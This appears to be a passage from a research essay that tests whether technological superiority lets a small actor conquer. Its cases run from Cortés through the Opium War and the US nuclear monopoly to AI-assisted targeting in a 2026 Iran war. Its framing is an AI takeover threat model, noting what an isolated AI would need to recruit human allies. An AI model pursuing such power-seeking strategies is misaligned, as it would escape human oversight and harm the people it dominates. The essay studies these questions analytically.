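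Kokotajlo also notes that Albuquerque's small force seized ports without the help of plague or civil war. But Albuquerque was not trying to conquer whole empires, so his case is weak evidence that Cortés or Pizarro could have succeeded against a healthy population. Townsend doubts that disease decided the Mexican war, because it weakened the Tlaxcalans as well as the Aztecs. Even so, it may have hurt the Aztecs more, since the Spaniards were receiving fresh men by sea.

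Sharman argues more broadly that Europeans had no general military superiority before the Industrial Revolution, when the gap in weapons became much larger. His article *Myths of military revolution* attributes their earlier expansion to local allies and especially to deference towards powerful non-Western states. Europeans dominated the sea largely because the major land powers cared little about it, according to the publisher's summary of *Empires of the Weak* at the London Review Bookshop. If so, the Portuguese were often taking something their strongest potential opponents did not think worth a major war.

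### How weapons helped to win allies

Historians of Mexico also disagree about how much technology mattered. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) rejects the story that Cortés and 500 Spaniards toppled an empire through better weapons, skill and courage. According to HistoryNet, a later book by Restall describes Cortés as "a mediocre captain" who managed to survive a civil war among Indigenous peoples.

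Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre of nobles at Cholula, a city the Spaniards passed through on their way to the Aztec capital. According to the history site Not Even Past, he thinks the Tlaxcalans used the Spaniards to punish Cholula for abandoning its alliance with them and joining the Aztecs.

Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have starved or been overwhelmed without allies, but she argues that technology kept those allies on their side. Metal armour stopped most arrows, crossbows and guns killed from a distance, and a few horsemen could scatter a crowd or raid a village for food. Ships mattered even more because they could keep bringing reinforcements. Seven ships arrived in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521.

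The Aztecs adapted quickly. They made longer spears to reach horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags to avoid gunfire, and sank a captured cannon in the lake because they could not use it. But they could not cut the Spanish supply line across the Atlantic.

The Aztecs also competed for allies, offering a year's tax relief to towns that did not join the Spaniards. Cortés burned towns that received Aztec messengers, but if a town surrendered, he treated it well. During the siege, many allies left him after the Aztecs captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards. The usual explanation is that they returned because Aztec priests had promised a great victory within eight days and it did not come. In Cortés's account, they returned after another ship had brought powder and crossbows. Townsend finds this account more convincing, although Cortés had an obvious interest in telling the king that supplies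 made the difference.

Diplomacy was central to the war in both interpretations. Cortés still needed allies, but Spanish weapons made his threats and promises more believable than those of the Aztecs. Towns had to guess who would win, and every town that joined him improved his chances.

This supports Kokotajlo's claim that a conqueror can start small, but also weakens the comparison with an isolated AI. Cortés's potential allies could see that more Spaniards were coming. An AI trying to recruit people the same way would need similar evidence that it was likely to win.

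### What happened to the allies' bargains

Tlaxcala had the most leverage while Cortés needed its army to take Tenochtitlan. Once it had helped him defeat the Aztecs, he no longer needed it against them. This is a version of Fearon's commitment problem, because the Spaniards could promise good treatment in 1519 but would have less reason to keep their word after 1521. Kokotajlo writes that they later broke treaties with their native allies and took control of the whole region.

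But Tlaxcala kept some leverage because the Spaniards still wanted soldiers. In *The 1522 Collective*, Townsend describes how the Spaniards pressed their allies into further campaigns that conquered the rest of Mexico and Central America over nearly a century. Carballo reports that Tlaxcala spent the rest of the sixteenth century defending its semi-autonomy as a recognised "Indian Republic".

Tlaxcala used history as well as military service to seek favor from the Spanish crown. Diego Muñoz Camargo, a historian of mixed ancestry, sailed to Spain to present King Philip II with an account of Tlaxcala's unfailing loyalty. One picture shows local people giving Cortés turkeys and other food at their first meeting, though other sources describe fighting. A map made by the Otomi, who lived on Tlaxcala's northern frontier and had fought alongside the Tlaxcalans, shows Spanish horsemen beheading people.

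Other allies tried force. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikels helped the Spaniards fight the K'iche', a neighbouring Maya people, but later turned against the Spaniards. Dyck describes a second Kaqchikel uprising between 1533 and 1535.

The Aztecs had almost nothing left to bargain with once they lost. The Spaniards had levelled most of the Aztecs' city, and they demanded back all the gold and jewels they had ever received. One leading priest refused to pay until Cuauhtemoc, the defeated ruler, calmed him down. The Aztecs could still resist in small ways. When Cortés ordered nobles to send their sons to a school run by friars, many families sent servants instead.

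### The three test questions

Spain could take what it wanted in Mexico and Peru with bearable losses and expense, but only with a great deal of local help. Cortés's allies supplied most of his army and suffered many of the losses, which greatly reduced the burden on Spain. Albuquerque could take many ports for Portugal with bearable losses and expense, but not Aden.

The Spaniards could not keep and use what they conquered without the local population's cooperation. In 1520, when the people of Tenochtitlan stopped feeding the Spaniards, the horses began to eat the straw mats on the floors. After the conquest, as commenters on Kokotajlo's talk pointed out, the Spaniards worked through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Most people gained little from being needed because the Spaniards could compel them to work.

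Portuguese ports often had too little farmland to feed themselves, and World History Encyclopedia describes them as constantly threatened by inland rulers. In 1698 the Omanis captured Mombasa despite its European-style fortifications.

Negotiation clearly changed the outcome in Mexico, where Tlaxcala's decision to change sides made the conquest possible and gained Tlaxcala better terms than the Aztecs received. Legal limits had much less effect. The Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, so Cortés wrote that Moctezuma had sworn loyalty to Spain before his people rebelled. Townsend does not believe this account, but on paper it made Aztec resistance treason and the conquest a lawful war.

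## Steamships and machine guns in the nineteenth century

The strongest historical support for the claim comes from the nineteenth century, because industry had given a few countries ships and guns that others could not quickly match. In the First Opium War (1839–1842), Britain defeated the Chinese empire with a force that peaked at about 12,000 men and, by its own count, lost 69 in combat. Cortés, by comparison, had needed tens of thousands of local allies to take one city. The historian Daniel Headrick thought that industrial ships and guns helped explain how Europeans conquered so much territory so fast, whatever their motives. *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of his 1979 article, focuses on river steamboats and rapid-firing guns.

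### Steamers on Chinese rivers

British merchants sold huge quantities of Indian opium in China. In 1839 the emperor's commissioner, Lin Zexu, confiscated their stocks at Canton (Guangzhou) and destroyed the opium. Britain wanted compensation and freer trade, but its planners knew it could not sustain a long land war in China, according to the encyclopedia article *The Steamboat*. The navy could attack coastal ports, but much of what mattered most to the emperor lay up rivers that large sailing ships had trouble navigating.

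The East India Company, which governed much of India for Britain, sent the Nemesis to fight on those rivers. It was an iron paddle steamer, 184 feet long, and its flat bottom let it float in only six feet of water when fully loaded. *Britain's Steam Empire* (2023) describes its main armament as two 32-pounder guns on swivels. Because it could move against wind and tide, it could tow the navy's big warships into range of a fort. It was a prototype that often ran aground and was hard to keep supplied with fuel, but China had no comparable ship.

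A British fleet of 48 ships had arrived in June 1840, before the Nemesis. It sailed north along the coast, looking for an official who would pass Britain's demands to the emperor, but the authorities at Ningpo (Ningbo) refused even to accept a letter. The fleet got an answer only in August, when it reached the approaches to Beijing. The emperor dismissed Lin, and his replacement, Qishan, persuaded the British to go back south by hinting at serious talks. Once they had left, he offered only part of the payment they had asked for.

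On 7 January 1841 the British captured two forts guarding the river route to Canton in about an hour. The steamship Nemesis landed some 600 Indian soldiers and blew up a war junk with a rocket. MIT Visualizing Cultures' *Hostilities*, an illustrated history of the First Opium War, puts the Chinese dead at 500 or more, against 38 British wounded. Within two weeks the Chinese negotiator, Qishan, agreed to give up Hong Kong, pay six million dollars, deal with Britain as an equal and reopen Canton to trade.

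Both governments rejected the deal, although both negotiators preferred it to more fighting. The emperor had Qishan sentenced to death but later commuted the sentence to exile. Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, dismissed his negotiator, Charles Elliot, for settling for the "lowest" possible terms.

The emperor was also misinformed about how the war was going. Lin had reported two early defeats as victories, and another official later assured the court that talk of the British reaching the Grand Canal was empty. Like the Russian leaders of 1904 in Fearon's example, he may have refused terms because he overestimated his own strength.

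The British then threatened Canton itself, and in May 1841 local officials and merchants bought them off with six million dollars. In the summer of 1842, British steamers towed warships 150 miles up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal, an artificial waterway that carried grain to the north. About 7,000 British troops took the city from some 3,000 defenders on 21 July. By early August the British had the walls of Nanking (Nanjing) within range and could cut the trade between southern and northern China. Yilibu, one of the Chinese negotiators, compared the region to a throat. He had spent months trying to learn the least Britain would accept, and on 29 August he and his colleagues signed a treaty aboard a British warship.

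A report to the British government in 1847 estimated Chinese casualties in the war at 18,000 to 20,000. Disease killed 448 men on the British side in the second half of 1840 alone, more than six times as many as died in combat in the entire war.

### The terms of the Treaty of Nanking

A treaty is a compromise if both sides gave up something they wanted in order to get the other's signature, and a dictated result if only one side did. For the Opium War, MIT Visualizing Cultures gives Palmerston's minimum conditions and the terms of the failed deal, and USC US-China Institute's *Treaty of Nanjing (Nanking), 1842* reproduces the final text.

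| | British minimum, late 1840 | Failed deal, January 1841 | Treaty, August 1842 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ports open to British trade | Five | Canton | The same five |
| Territory | An island | Hong Kong, with limited rights | Hong Kong, in perpetuity |
| Payment by China | Value of the opium and cost of the expedition | 6 million dollars | 21 million dollars |

The 21 million consisted of six million for the opium, twelve million for the expedition and three million for debts that Chinese merchants owed to British ones. China also had to abolish the group of licensed merchants through which all foreigners at Canton had been forced to trade. Britain agreed to deduct any ransoms it had collected from Chinese cities after 1 August 1841, which excluded the six million from Canton. China ended up with a much worse deal by refusing the terms of January 1841 and fighting on.

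The timetable for withdrawal also favoured the stronger side. British forces would leave Nanking and the Grand Canal after the first instalment, but they would hold two island positions until China had paid in full and opened the ports. This dealt with the commitment problem for Britain, because China could not wait for the troops to go and then stop paying, but China held nothing comparable to make Britain keep its side of the agreement.

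Britain did not get everything it wanted on opium. Apart from the compensation, the treaty did not mention the trade, which remained illegal in China, and the two countries went to war again in 1856. The United States and France had obtained their own treaties in 1844. According to MIT Visualizing Cultures' *The First Unequal Treaty*, the system that grew out of these agreements rested on three provisions: foreigners were exempt from Chinese law, any privilege granted to one country went to the others too, and China could not freely raise its tariffs to protect its industries.

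### Omdurman

In Sudan, Britain did not want a treaty. In the early 1880s a religious leader who called himself the Mahdi, or guided one, led a revolt against Egyptian rule, and his followers took Khartoum in 1885. In 1896 General Herbert Kitchener began to reconquer the country for Britain and Egypt, which was already under British occupation. He built a railway across the desert so his supplies could bypass a long bend of the Nile and its rapids.

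On 2 September 1898, Kitchener led 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers at Omdurman, across the river from Khartoum. They faced between 35,000 and 50,000 men under the Mahdi's successor, the Khalifa. Kitchener's army had modern rifles, artillery and 44 Maxim guns, more than half of them on gunboats in the river. The Maxim used its own recoil to reload and could fire around 600 rounds a minute. The Khalifa's men had some rifles, but many carried only swords and spears, and they charged across open ground in daylight.

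About 12,000 of them died, 13,000 were wounded and 5,000 became prisoners. Kitchener lost 48 dead and 382 wounded, or one death for every 250 on the other side. Nearly half of his dead came from one cavalry regiment, the 21st Lancers, which charged into hidden infantry and fought at close quarters, where the Maxims were no help.

The Khalifa escaped, but a smaller force killed him in November 1899, losing three men. His state then ceased to exist. Britain had not offered the state a share of anything, and it had no means of demanding one.

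The casualties resulted from the Khalifa's tactics as well as Kitchener's guns. *Imperialism and War Technology* notes that African and Asian armies usually attacked, even though the new guns greatly favored defenders. European generals learned of this advantage in the First World War. Guerrillas who avoided charging the guns were much harder to defeat.

Better weapons could also fail in the wrong conditions. In 1883 the Mahdi's forces destroyed an Egyptian army that had artillery and machine guns, after its British commander led it deep into dry country where it ran short of water. During the Opium War, rain near Canton made the muskets of a detachment of Indian soldiers misfire, and villagers armed with spears and hoes surrounded the detachment until help arrived. The British also had to give up an attack on Hangzhou because the bay was too shallow for their large warships. Headrick's *Power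 over Peoples* gives two reasons why superior technology does not guarantee conquest. The technology depends on a particular environment, and the society under attack may respond in ways the attacker did not expect.

### Japan and Ethiopia

Japan responded by learning from its opponents. Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived near Edo (now Tokyo) in July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers. He brought a letter from the American president asking for trade, supplies for passing ships and good treatment of shipwrecked sailors. He said he would return for an answer. Japanese officials knew what might happen if they refused, because Chinese accounts of the Opium War had quickly reached Japan.

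Perry returned to Japan in early 1854 with a larger squadron. The treaty he signed that March gave American ships access to two ports for supplies and protected stranded sailors, but it did not open Japan to general trade. Perry had threatened a much weaker opponent with his warships, but he still compromised and accepted less than he had asked for.

In 1858 the American consul in Japan, Townsend Harris, obtained a full trade treaty after warning that the British and French, who were then fighting China, would demand worse terms. The treaty put Americans in Japan under American consular courts and took away Japan's control of its tariffs. European governments soon obtained similar terms.

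Opponents of the Japanese government overthrew it in 1868, and the new rulers began building a conscript army, a steam navy, railways and factories. They also wrote law codes on European models, because foreign governments refused to subject their citizens to the existing Japanese courts. Japan tried to renegotiate the treaties in 1872 and failed. In 1894 Britain agreed to give up its courts in Japan from 1899, and in exchange Japan let British subjects live and trade outside the treaty ports. Japan regained full control over its tariffs in 1911, more than half a century after losing it.

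It is hard to say how much of this was due to warships and how much to the law codes. Britain signed shortly before Japan's war with China in 1894–95, so it was not reacting to the Japanese victory. It also wanted a friendly Japan for its own reasons, including its rivalry with Russia. Japan's own experience of unequal treaties did not stop it from using warships to impose one on Korea in 1876.

Ethiopia did not have time to industrialise, so it bought its weapons. In 1889, Emperor Menelik II signed a treaty with Italy. The Amharic version allowed him to use Italy's diplomats to deal with other countries, but the Italian version required him to, and Italy claimed on this basis that Ethiopia was its protectorate. Menelik renounced the treaty. By then he had obtained large numbers of modern rifles, many from Italy, and he got more through France and Russia, which had no interest in seeing Italy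 succeed.

The armies met at Adwa on 1 March 1896. The Italian commander had about 17,000 men, including thousands of Eritreans, and his columns lost touch with one another in mountains the Italians had mapped badly. Menelik had perhaps 100,000 men, most with firearms, and his own artillery. Around 6,000 men died on the Italian side, and news of the defeat brought down the government in Rome. Ethiopian losses were also in the thousands, so the battle was far less one-sided than Omdurman. Because the Ethiopians had modern rifles, Italy had little advantage in weapons to offset their much larger numbers.

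In the peace treaty that October, Italy recognised Ethiopia's full independence, and Menelik let Italy keep Eritrea, its colony on the Red Sea.

*Imperialism and War Technology* reports that European governments took great care to keep their newest guns from Africans and Asians, and that groups which did get some were remarkably hard to subdue. Withholding the guns required rival governments and their arms dealers to cooperate. Menelik could take advantage of their rivalry because no single country controlled the supply. But Italy returned in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, which Ethiopia could not match, and occupied the country until 1941.

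### Governing what the guns had won

After Omdurman, Britain ran a territory of about a million square miles with a few hundred British officials at most, who relied on Egyptian and Sudanese clerks, soldiers and local leaders. When the Ottoman sultan called on Muslims to fight Britain during the First World War, the government sought the help of the Mahdi's son, Abd al-Rahman. British Maxim guns had destroyed his father's state less than twenty years earlier, but the government could not get his family's help by force. It let him rebuild his following, and he became one of the most powerful men in the country.

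This way of governing is called indirect rule. In northern Nigeria, which Britain had conquered by 1903, Frederick Lugard left the Muslim emirs in office to collect taxes and run courts under British supervision. He could remove an emir who defied him, but he still needed emirs to govern, because the British government expected colonies to pay for themselves and a British official cost far more than a local one.

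Sara Berry's *Hegemony on a Shoestring* (1992) argues that colonial governments in Africa tried to save money by ruling through local custom, but Africans disagreed about what the customs were, and officials kept getting drawn into those disputes. Ronald Robinson had made a broader argument in 1972, that empire was a series of bargains with local collaborators, and that the terms of these bargains changed with how much each side needed the other. He thought European rule ended when Europeans ran out of local people willing to work with them.

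In terms of Fearon's model, the cost of governing kept the bargaining range wide after the fighting was over. The gains went mostly to people the rulers found useful, such as emirs, and much less to the farmers they taxed. But ordinary people could also raise the cost of governing. In south-eastern Nigeria, where many communities had no chiefs, the British appointed some. In 1929 tens of thousands of women, fearing a new tax, attacked the courts these men ran and demanded their removal. Troops and police killed about fifty of the women. Nevertheless, the government later replaced the system of appointed chiefs.

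### The three test questions

Britain took what it wanted in China and Sudan with losses it could bear, and its losses at Omdurman were tiny compared with the size of the armies. Perry got what he wanted from Japan without fighting. Italy failed to get what it wanted from Ethiopia because it was defeated at Adwa.

The victors needed cooperation almost everywhere to keep and use their gains. Britain could hold Hong Kong with its navy, but it profited from the open ports only because Chinese merchants traded there. It also needed a Chinese government that could raise 21 million dollars, which was a good reason to leave the emperor on his throne. In Sudan and Nigeria, Britain depended on local intermediaries throughout its rule.

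The cases that come closest to showing that technological superiority makes diplomacy ineffective are China and Sudan. Negotiation made little difference to the terms at Nanking and none to the fate of the Khalifa's state, although bargaining resumed in Sudan once Britain had to govern it. Japan did better through negotiation, first refusing to grant Perry trading rights and later regaining control of its courts and tariffs. In Ethiopia, diplomacy mattered most before the battle of Adwa, when the country used it to obtain rifles.

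Parliament also came close to checking the British government. In April 1840, with the expedition already on its way, the House of Commons debated a motion condemning the government's handling of China. The government survived by nine votes, 271 to 262.

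## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb. It was far more powerful than the guns Britain used at Omdurman, but those guns had destroyed an army and left a country that Britain could still govern, which was much harder to do with an atomic bomb. During those four years, the Soviet Union brought communist governments to power across Eastern Europe, rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb.

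### A small arsenal

A month after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 atomic bombs, and ideally 466, when the country had enough material for only one or two.

The size of the arsenal was secret even from most of Congress. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained in a 1949 speech that only a few people knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). The government did not release official figures for the early years until 1993 (Federation of American Scientists, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, 2013). From 1946 on, the numbers below are for the middle of each year.

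| Year | Bombs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 (December) | 2 | Many of the scientists who built the first bombs were leaving |
| 1946 | 9 | Technical trouble threatened the reactors that made plutonium |
| 1947 | 13 | None fully assembled, and no teams ready to assemble them |
| 1948 | 50 | Still none assembled, and only about thirty bombers able to carry them |
| 1949 | About 170 | The first mass-produced design entered the arsenal in March |

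Planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) quotes someone as saying that President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned in 1947 how few the United States had. Each bomb weighed about five tons, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Production improved after tests in spring 1948, which included a new core that gave 75 percent more explosive force from the same amount of material.

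Even the larger arsenal of 1949 might not have won a war. That May, a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. They did not expect it to make the Soviet government surrender or to stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe.

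Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb and spied for Moscow, passed on American production figures in 1945. Stalin may therefore have known more about the arsenal than most US senators did, and secrecy may have done little to make it look more threatening to him than it was.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier serving as Truman's negotiator, presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect every country. No state could use its veto to escape punishment for cheating. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

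The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls later. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

This was a commitment problem. If the United States destroyed its bombs first, it would have to trust the Soviet Union not to build any in secret. If the Soviet Union accepted inspection first, it would have to stop its own programme and expose its territory to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. The Americans would also still know how to make them, so they could rearm much faster if the agreement broke down. But better terms might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had already ordered a crash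 programme to build a Soviet bomb.

### Eastern Europe and Berlin

James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked jokingly whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Molotov made no important concessions over Romania and Bulgaria, and the meeting ended without agreement. The Soviet army already occupied most of Eastern Europe. Local communists and their Soviet backers rigged Poland's election in January 1947 and took full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

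The Soviet Union did back down in Iran, where its troops had stayed past a March 1946 deadline for leaving. They left that May, after Iran had complained to the United Nations and promised an oil concession, which its parliament later refused to approve. Truman claimed years later that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no trace of one.

In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, which had more than two million inhabitants and lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Stalin wanted to stop the United States, Britain and France from creating a West German state. Truman sent sixty B-29 bombers to Britain and let people assume they could carry atomic bombs, although these planes could not. The Western allies supplied the city by air for eleven months. Stalin then lifted the blockade in return for a meeting of foreign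 ministers and an end to Western restrictions on trade with his zone, but he did not stop the creation of the West German state.

The monopoly did not deter the Berlin blockade, but it may have helped keep the confrontation peaceful, since Soviet forces did not try to shoot down the transport planes. The Soviet Union had other reasons to be careful, including its enormous losses in the Second World War. Truman was also careful, and rejected a proposal to force an armed convoy through to the city.

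On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the one used on Nagasaki. American intelligence had expected the first Soviet test most likely in mid-1953. The United States still had far more bombs, and Soviet planes could reach most American cities only on one-way flights. The Soviet Union took several more years to develop a dependable second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked.

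### Proposals for preventive war

Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, also favoured an early attack.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on how states might manage advanced AI, says that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. His position was usually more conditional. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons. He thought Stalin would probably give way. If Stalin did not, Russell preferred a war while only one side had the bomb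 to a later war in which both did. He denied for years that he had advocated this, then admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959.

This is the reasoning of the declining side in Fearon's model, which attacks now because it expects a worse bargain later. But under the same model, the United States would do better to wait, even as its position worsened, if it expected to keep most of what it valued after the Soviets had a bomb, while a war would mean losing Western Europe and perhaps still not defeating the Soviet army.

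NSC-68, a policy paper for the National Security Council, made much the same judgement in April 1950. It concluded that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet government surrender and would leave its army able to dominate most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The government also disciplined officials who disagreed in public. When the head of the Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, told a reporter that September that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week, the Air Force suspended him.

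### Do nuclear weapons make threats work?

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann concluded that countries with nuclear weapons are no better than countries without them at making others give way. They gave a fuller account in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book.

The study used 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Some threats came from several states at once, so the episodes gave 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of those pairs. A threat counted as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

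Threats by nuclear challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for other challengers. When the challenger had nuclear weapons and its target had none, the rate was 16 percent, compared with 33 percent otherwise. The overall difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, so the lower rates do not show that nuclear weapons weaken threats. Nuclear challengers still showed no advantage when the researchers counted partial compliance or limited use of force as success.

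Matthew Kroenig found the opposite in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He studied 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and counted each state's result against each opponent separately, which gave 52 cases. He classed a state as superior if it had more warheads than its opponent, and as victorious if it achieved its basic goals. The superior side won about half the time, and the inferior side about one time in seven.

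Kroenig's explanation relies on brinkmanship, in which both sides let the risk of nuclear war rise until one backs down. Suppose each side would gain 10 from winning a crisis, but in a nuclear war the first would lose 90 and the second 190. The first should accept a risk of war of up to 10/(10 + 90), or 10 percent, while the second should accept only 10/(10 + 190), or 5 percent, and so backs down sooner.

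But if the two sides' losses in a nuclear war would be 1,990 and 2,090, both should give up once the risk of war reaches about half a percent, and the extra warheads hardly matter. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, Charles Glaser argued that Kroenig had not overcome the long-standing case that superiority does not matter when both sides can destroy each other. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that his result disappeared under other reasonable coding and statistical choices, and that a secure second strike mattered instead.

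Kroenig's result, even if correct, is compatible with Sechser and Fuhrmann's. He compared nuclear states with one another, while they compared nuclear states with non-nuclear ones. He also counted any victory in a crisis, including successful defence and the use of force. A large arsenal might therefore help a state avoid losing a crisis without helping it take anything from a rival.

Some of the disagreement comes from the database Kroenig used. According to *Standoffs*, about 85 percent of its crises contain no coercive threat. The database counts the rescue of hostages from the Congo in 1964 as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although the United States had neither demanded anything from Moscow nor won any concession from it.

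Success rates can also mislead because they do not reflect how much a state demanded. If strong states always demanded 80 percent of whatever was in dispute and weak states 20 percent, and targets accepted half of each group's demands, both groups would have the same success rate but the strong states would gain four times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states make demands that are harder to win, and found that a smaller share of their demands concerned territory or leadership (51 percent, against 72 percent for nonnuclear states). This answers part of the objection, but it does not measure how much each state demanded.

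Most of the cases on both sides did not involve nuclear threats. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found such threats in only 12 percent of Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases with a nuclear challenger, and 17 percent of Kroenig's. They identified ten nuclear threats since 1945 meant to make an opponent do something, and judged three successful: the American threats to Japan in 1945 and over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. They excluded the Berlin blockade because they considered the American threat there a deterrent, meant to prevent an action.

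Their explanation is that opponents who see a nuclear threat coming can avoid the crisis, so those who stay in it tend to be very determined. A one-sided arsenal should help most when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan. Downes and Glaser (2026) keep this argument in the published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*. It fits the monopoly years fairly well. Stalin knew about the bomb when he blockaded Berlin, and he chose a form of pressure that left the Americans to decide whether to start shooting.

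These statistical studies provide little evidence about 1945–1949. Kroenig's cases begin only once two countries had the bomb, and Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of failed nuclear challengers contains no American threat before 1964. Their figures for disputes in which only one side had nuclear weapons come mostly from later cases involving countries such as Panama and Serbia.

### Why the monopoly achieved so little

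The shortage of bombs is a good explanation for the first years, when an attack would have hurt the Soviet Union badly but left its army free to take Western Europe. It is a weaker explanation for later years. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand warheads and China had none, yet the Korean War ended with the two sides near where they had started. President Eisenhower later claimed that nuclear threats had brought China to terms, but Downes and Glaser found no convincing evidence that anyone had delivered such a threat. China's ally, the Soviet Union, had nuclear weapons by then, so this is an imperfect test.

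The American lead was also short. The Soviet Union only had to hold out for a few years, and even a very firm American threat of future punishment would lose force once the Soviets had their own bombs. But Sechser and Fuhrmann's later cases include many target countries that were never going to build a bomb, and they refused American demands anyway.

Their own explanation is that nuclear threats are too large to be believed. A nuclear bomb can destroy a disputed city but cannot capture it intact or free hostages. Using one would probably turn other countries against the attacker and encourage them to seek nuclear weapons themselves. Few demands are important enough to justify those consequences, and the target knows this. In 1968 North Korea seized an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, and ignored the American demand to release it. Returning the ship would have done little harm to North Korea's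 security, but the American nuclear arsenal did not make the demand any more effective.

American leaders were also reluctant to kill so many people. On 10 August 1945 Truman ordered the military not to drop any more atomic bombs on Japan without his permission, and told his cabinet that he hated the thought of killing another 100,000 people. During the Berlin blockade he refused to hand the bombs over to the military. It is hard to know how much this restraint mattered against the Soviet Union, because his advisers also doubted that an attack would work.

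Some of these limits would change more than others if a weapon could be used selectively, for example to switch off a city's air defences or wreck one uranium plant without killing anyone. Threats to use it would be much easier to believe, and the moral objection to mass killing would mostly no longer apply, although people might still object to dominating another country.

Scarcity and a short lead could still limit such a weapon, but its owner might be able to extend the lead by sabotaging the rival's work. In the late 1940s the United States could not easily have done this, because it knew little about where the Soviet atomic plants were.

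A rival with nuclear weapons would remain dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its opponents in other ways but they can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", which removes their ability to retaliate. A state with only subnuclear dominance has to win without provoking a nuclear response. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of limited conventional force against nuclear powers, concludes that this is possible but should be rare, because the restraint needed to avoid escalation also makes it harder to win.

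### The three test questions

The United States could not take what it wanted from the Soviet Union without unacceptable losses. It could have destroyed many Soviet cities, but it would probably have lost Western Europe, and it could not make the Soviet army leave Poland without a major war.

Nobody knows whether the United States could have kept and used such gains without local cooperation, but the occupation of Japan suggests that it could not. Even after two atomic bombs and an unconditional surrender, the Americans governed Japan through its existing civil service and kept the emperor on his throne, partly because he could persuade his soldiers to lay down their arms.

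Negotiations produced no agreement on atomic control, but they helped end the Berlin blockade once the airlift had shown that the city could survive. Truman kept the bombs under civilian control, and his government rejected preventive war. Institutional limits probably mattered less in that decision than the warning his government had received that such a war would probably fail.

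## The war against Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme. Like the Soviet Union before August 1949, Iran had no nuclear weapons. The attackers also had advantages that the United States had lacked over the Soviet Union in the late 1940s: Iran had no army that could overrun Western Europe, American and Israeli weapons could hit a single building, and AI helped choose the targets. Nine months later, Iran was still keeping most ships out of the Strait of Hormuz, and the American navy was blockading Iran.

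### What AI contributed

American commanders used the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and proposes targets. According to The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* (2026), Palantir's programs can also rank targets and recommend weapons, taking account of what is in stock and what has worked before. Maven incorporated Anthropic's AI model Claude. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American forces in the region, said such tools let commanders decide faster than the enemy could react.

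O'Connor (2026) reports in the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, or about 400 a day. These totals do not show how much AI added to the pace, because the United States had assembled its largest force in the region since 2003 and would have hit many targets without AI.

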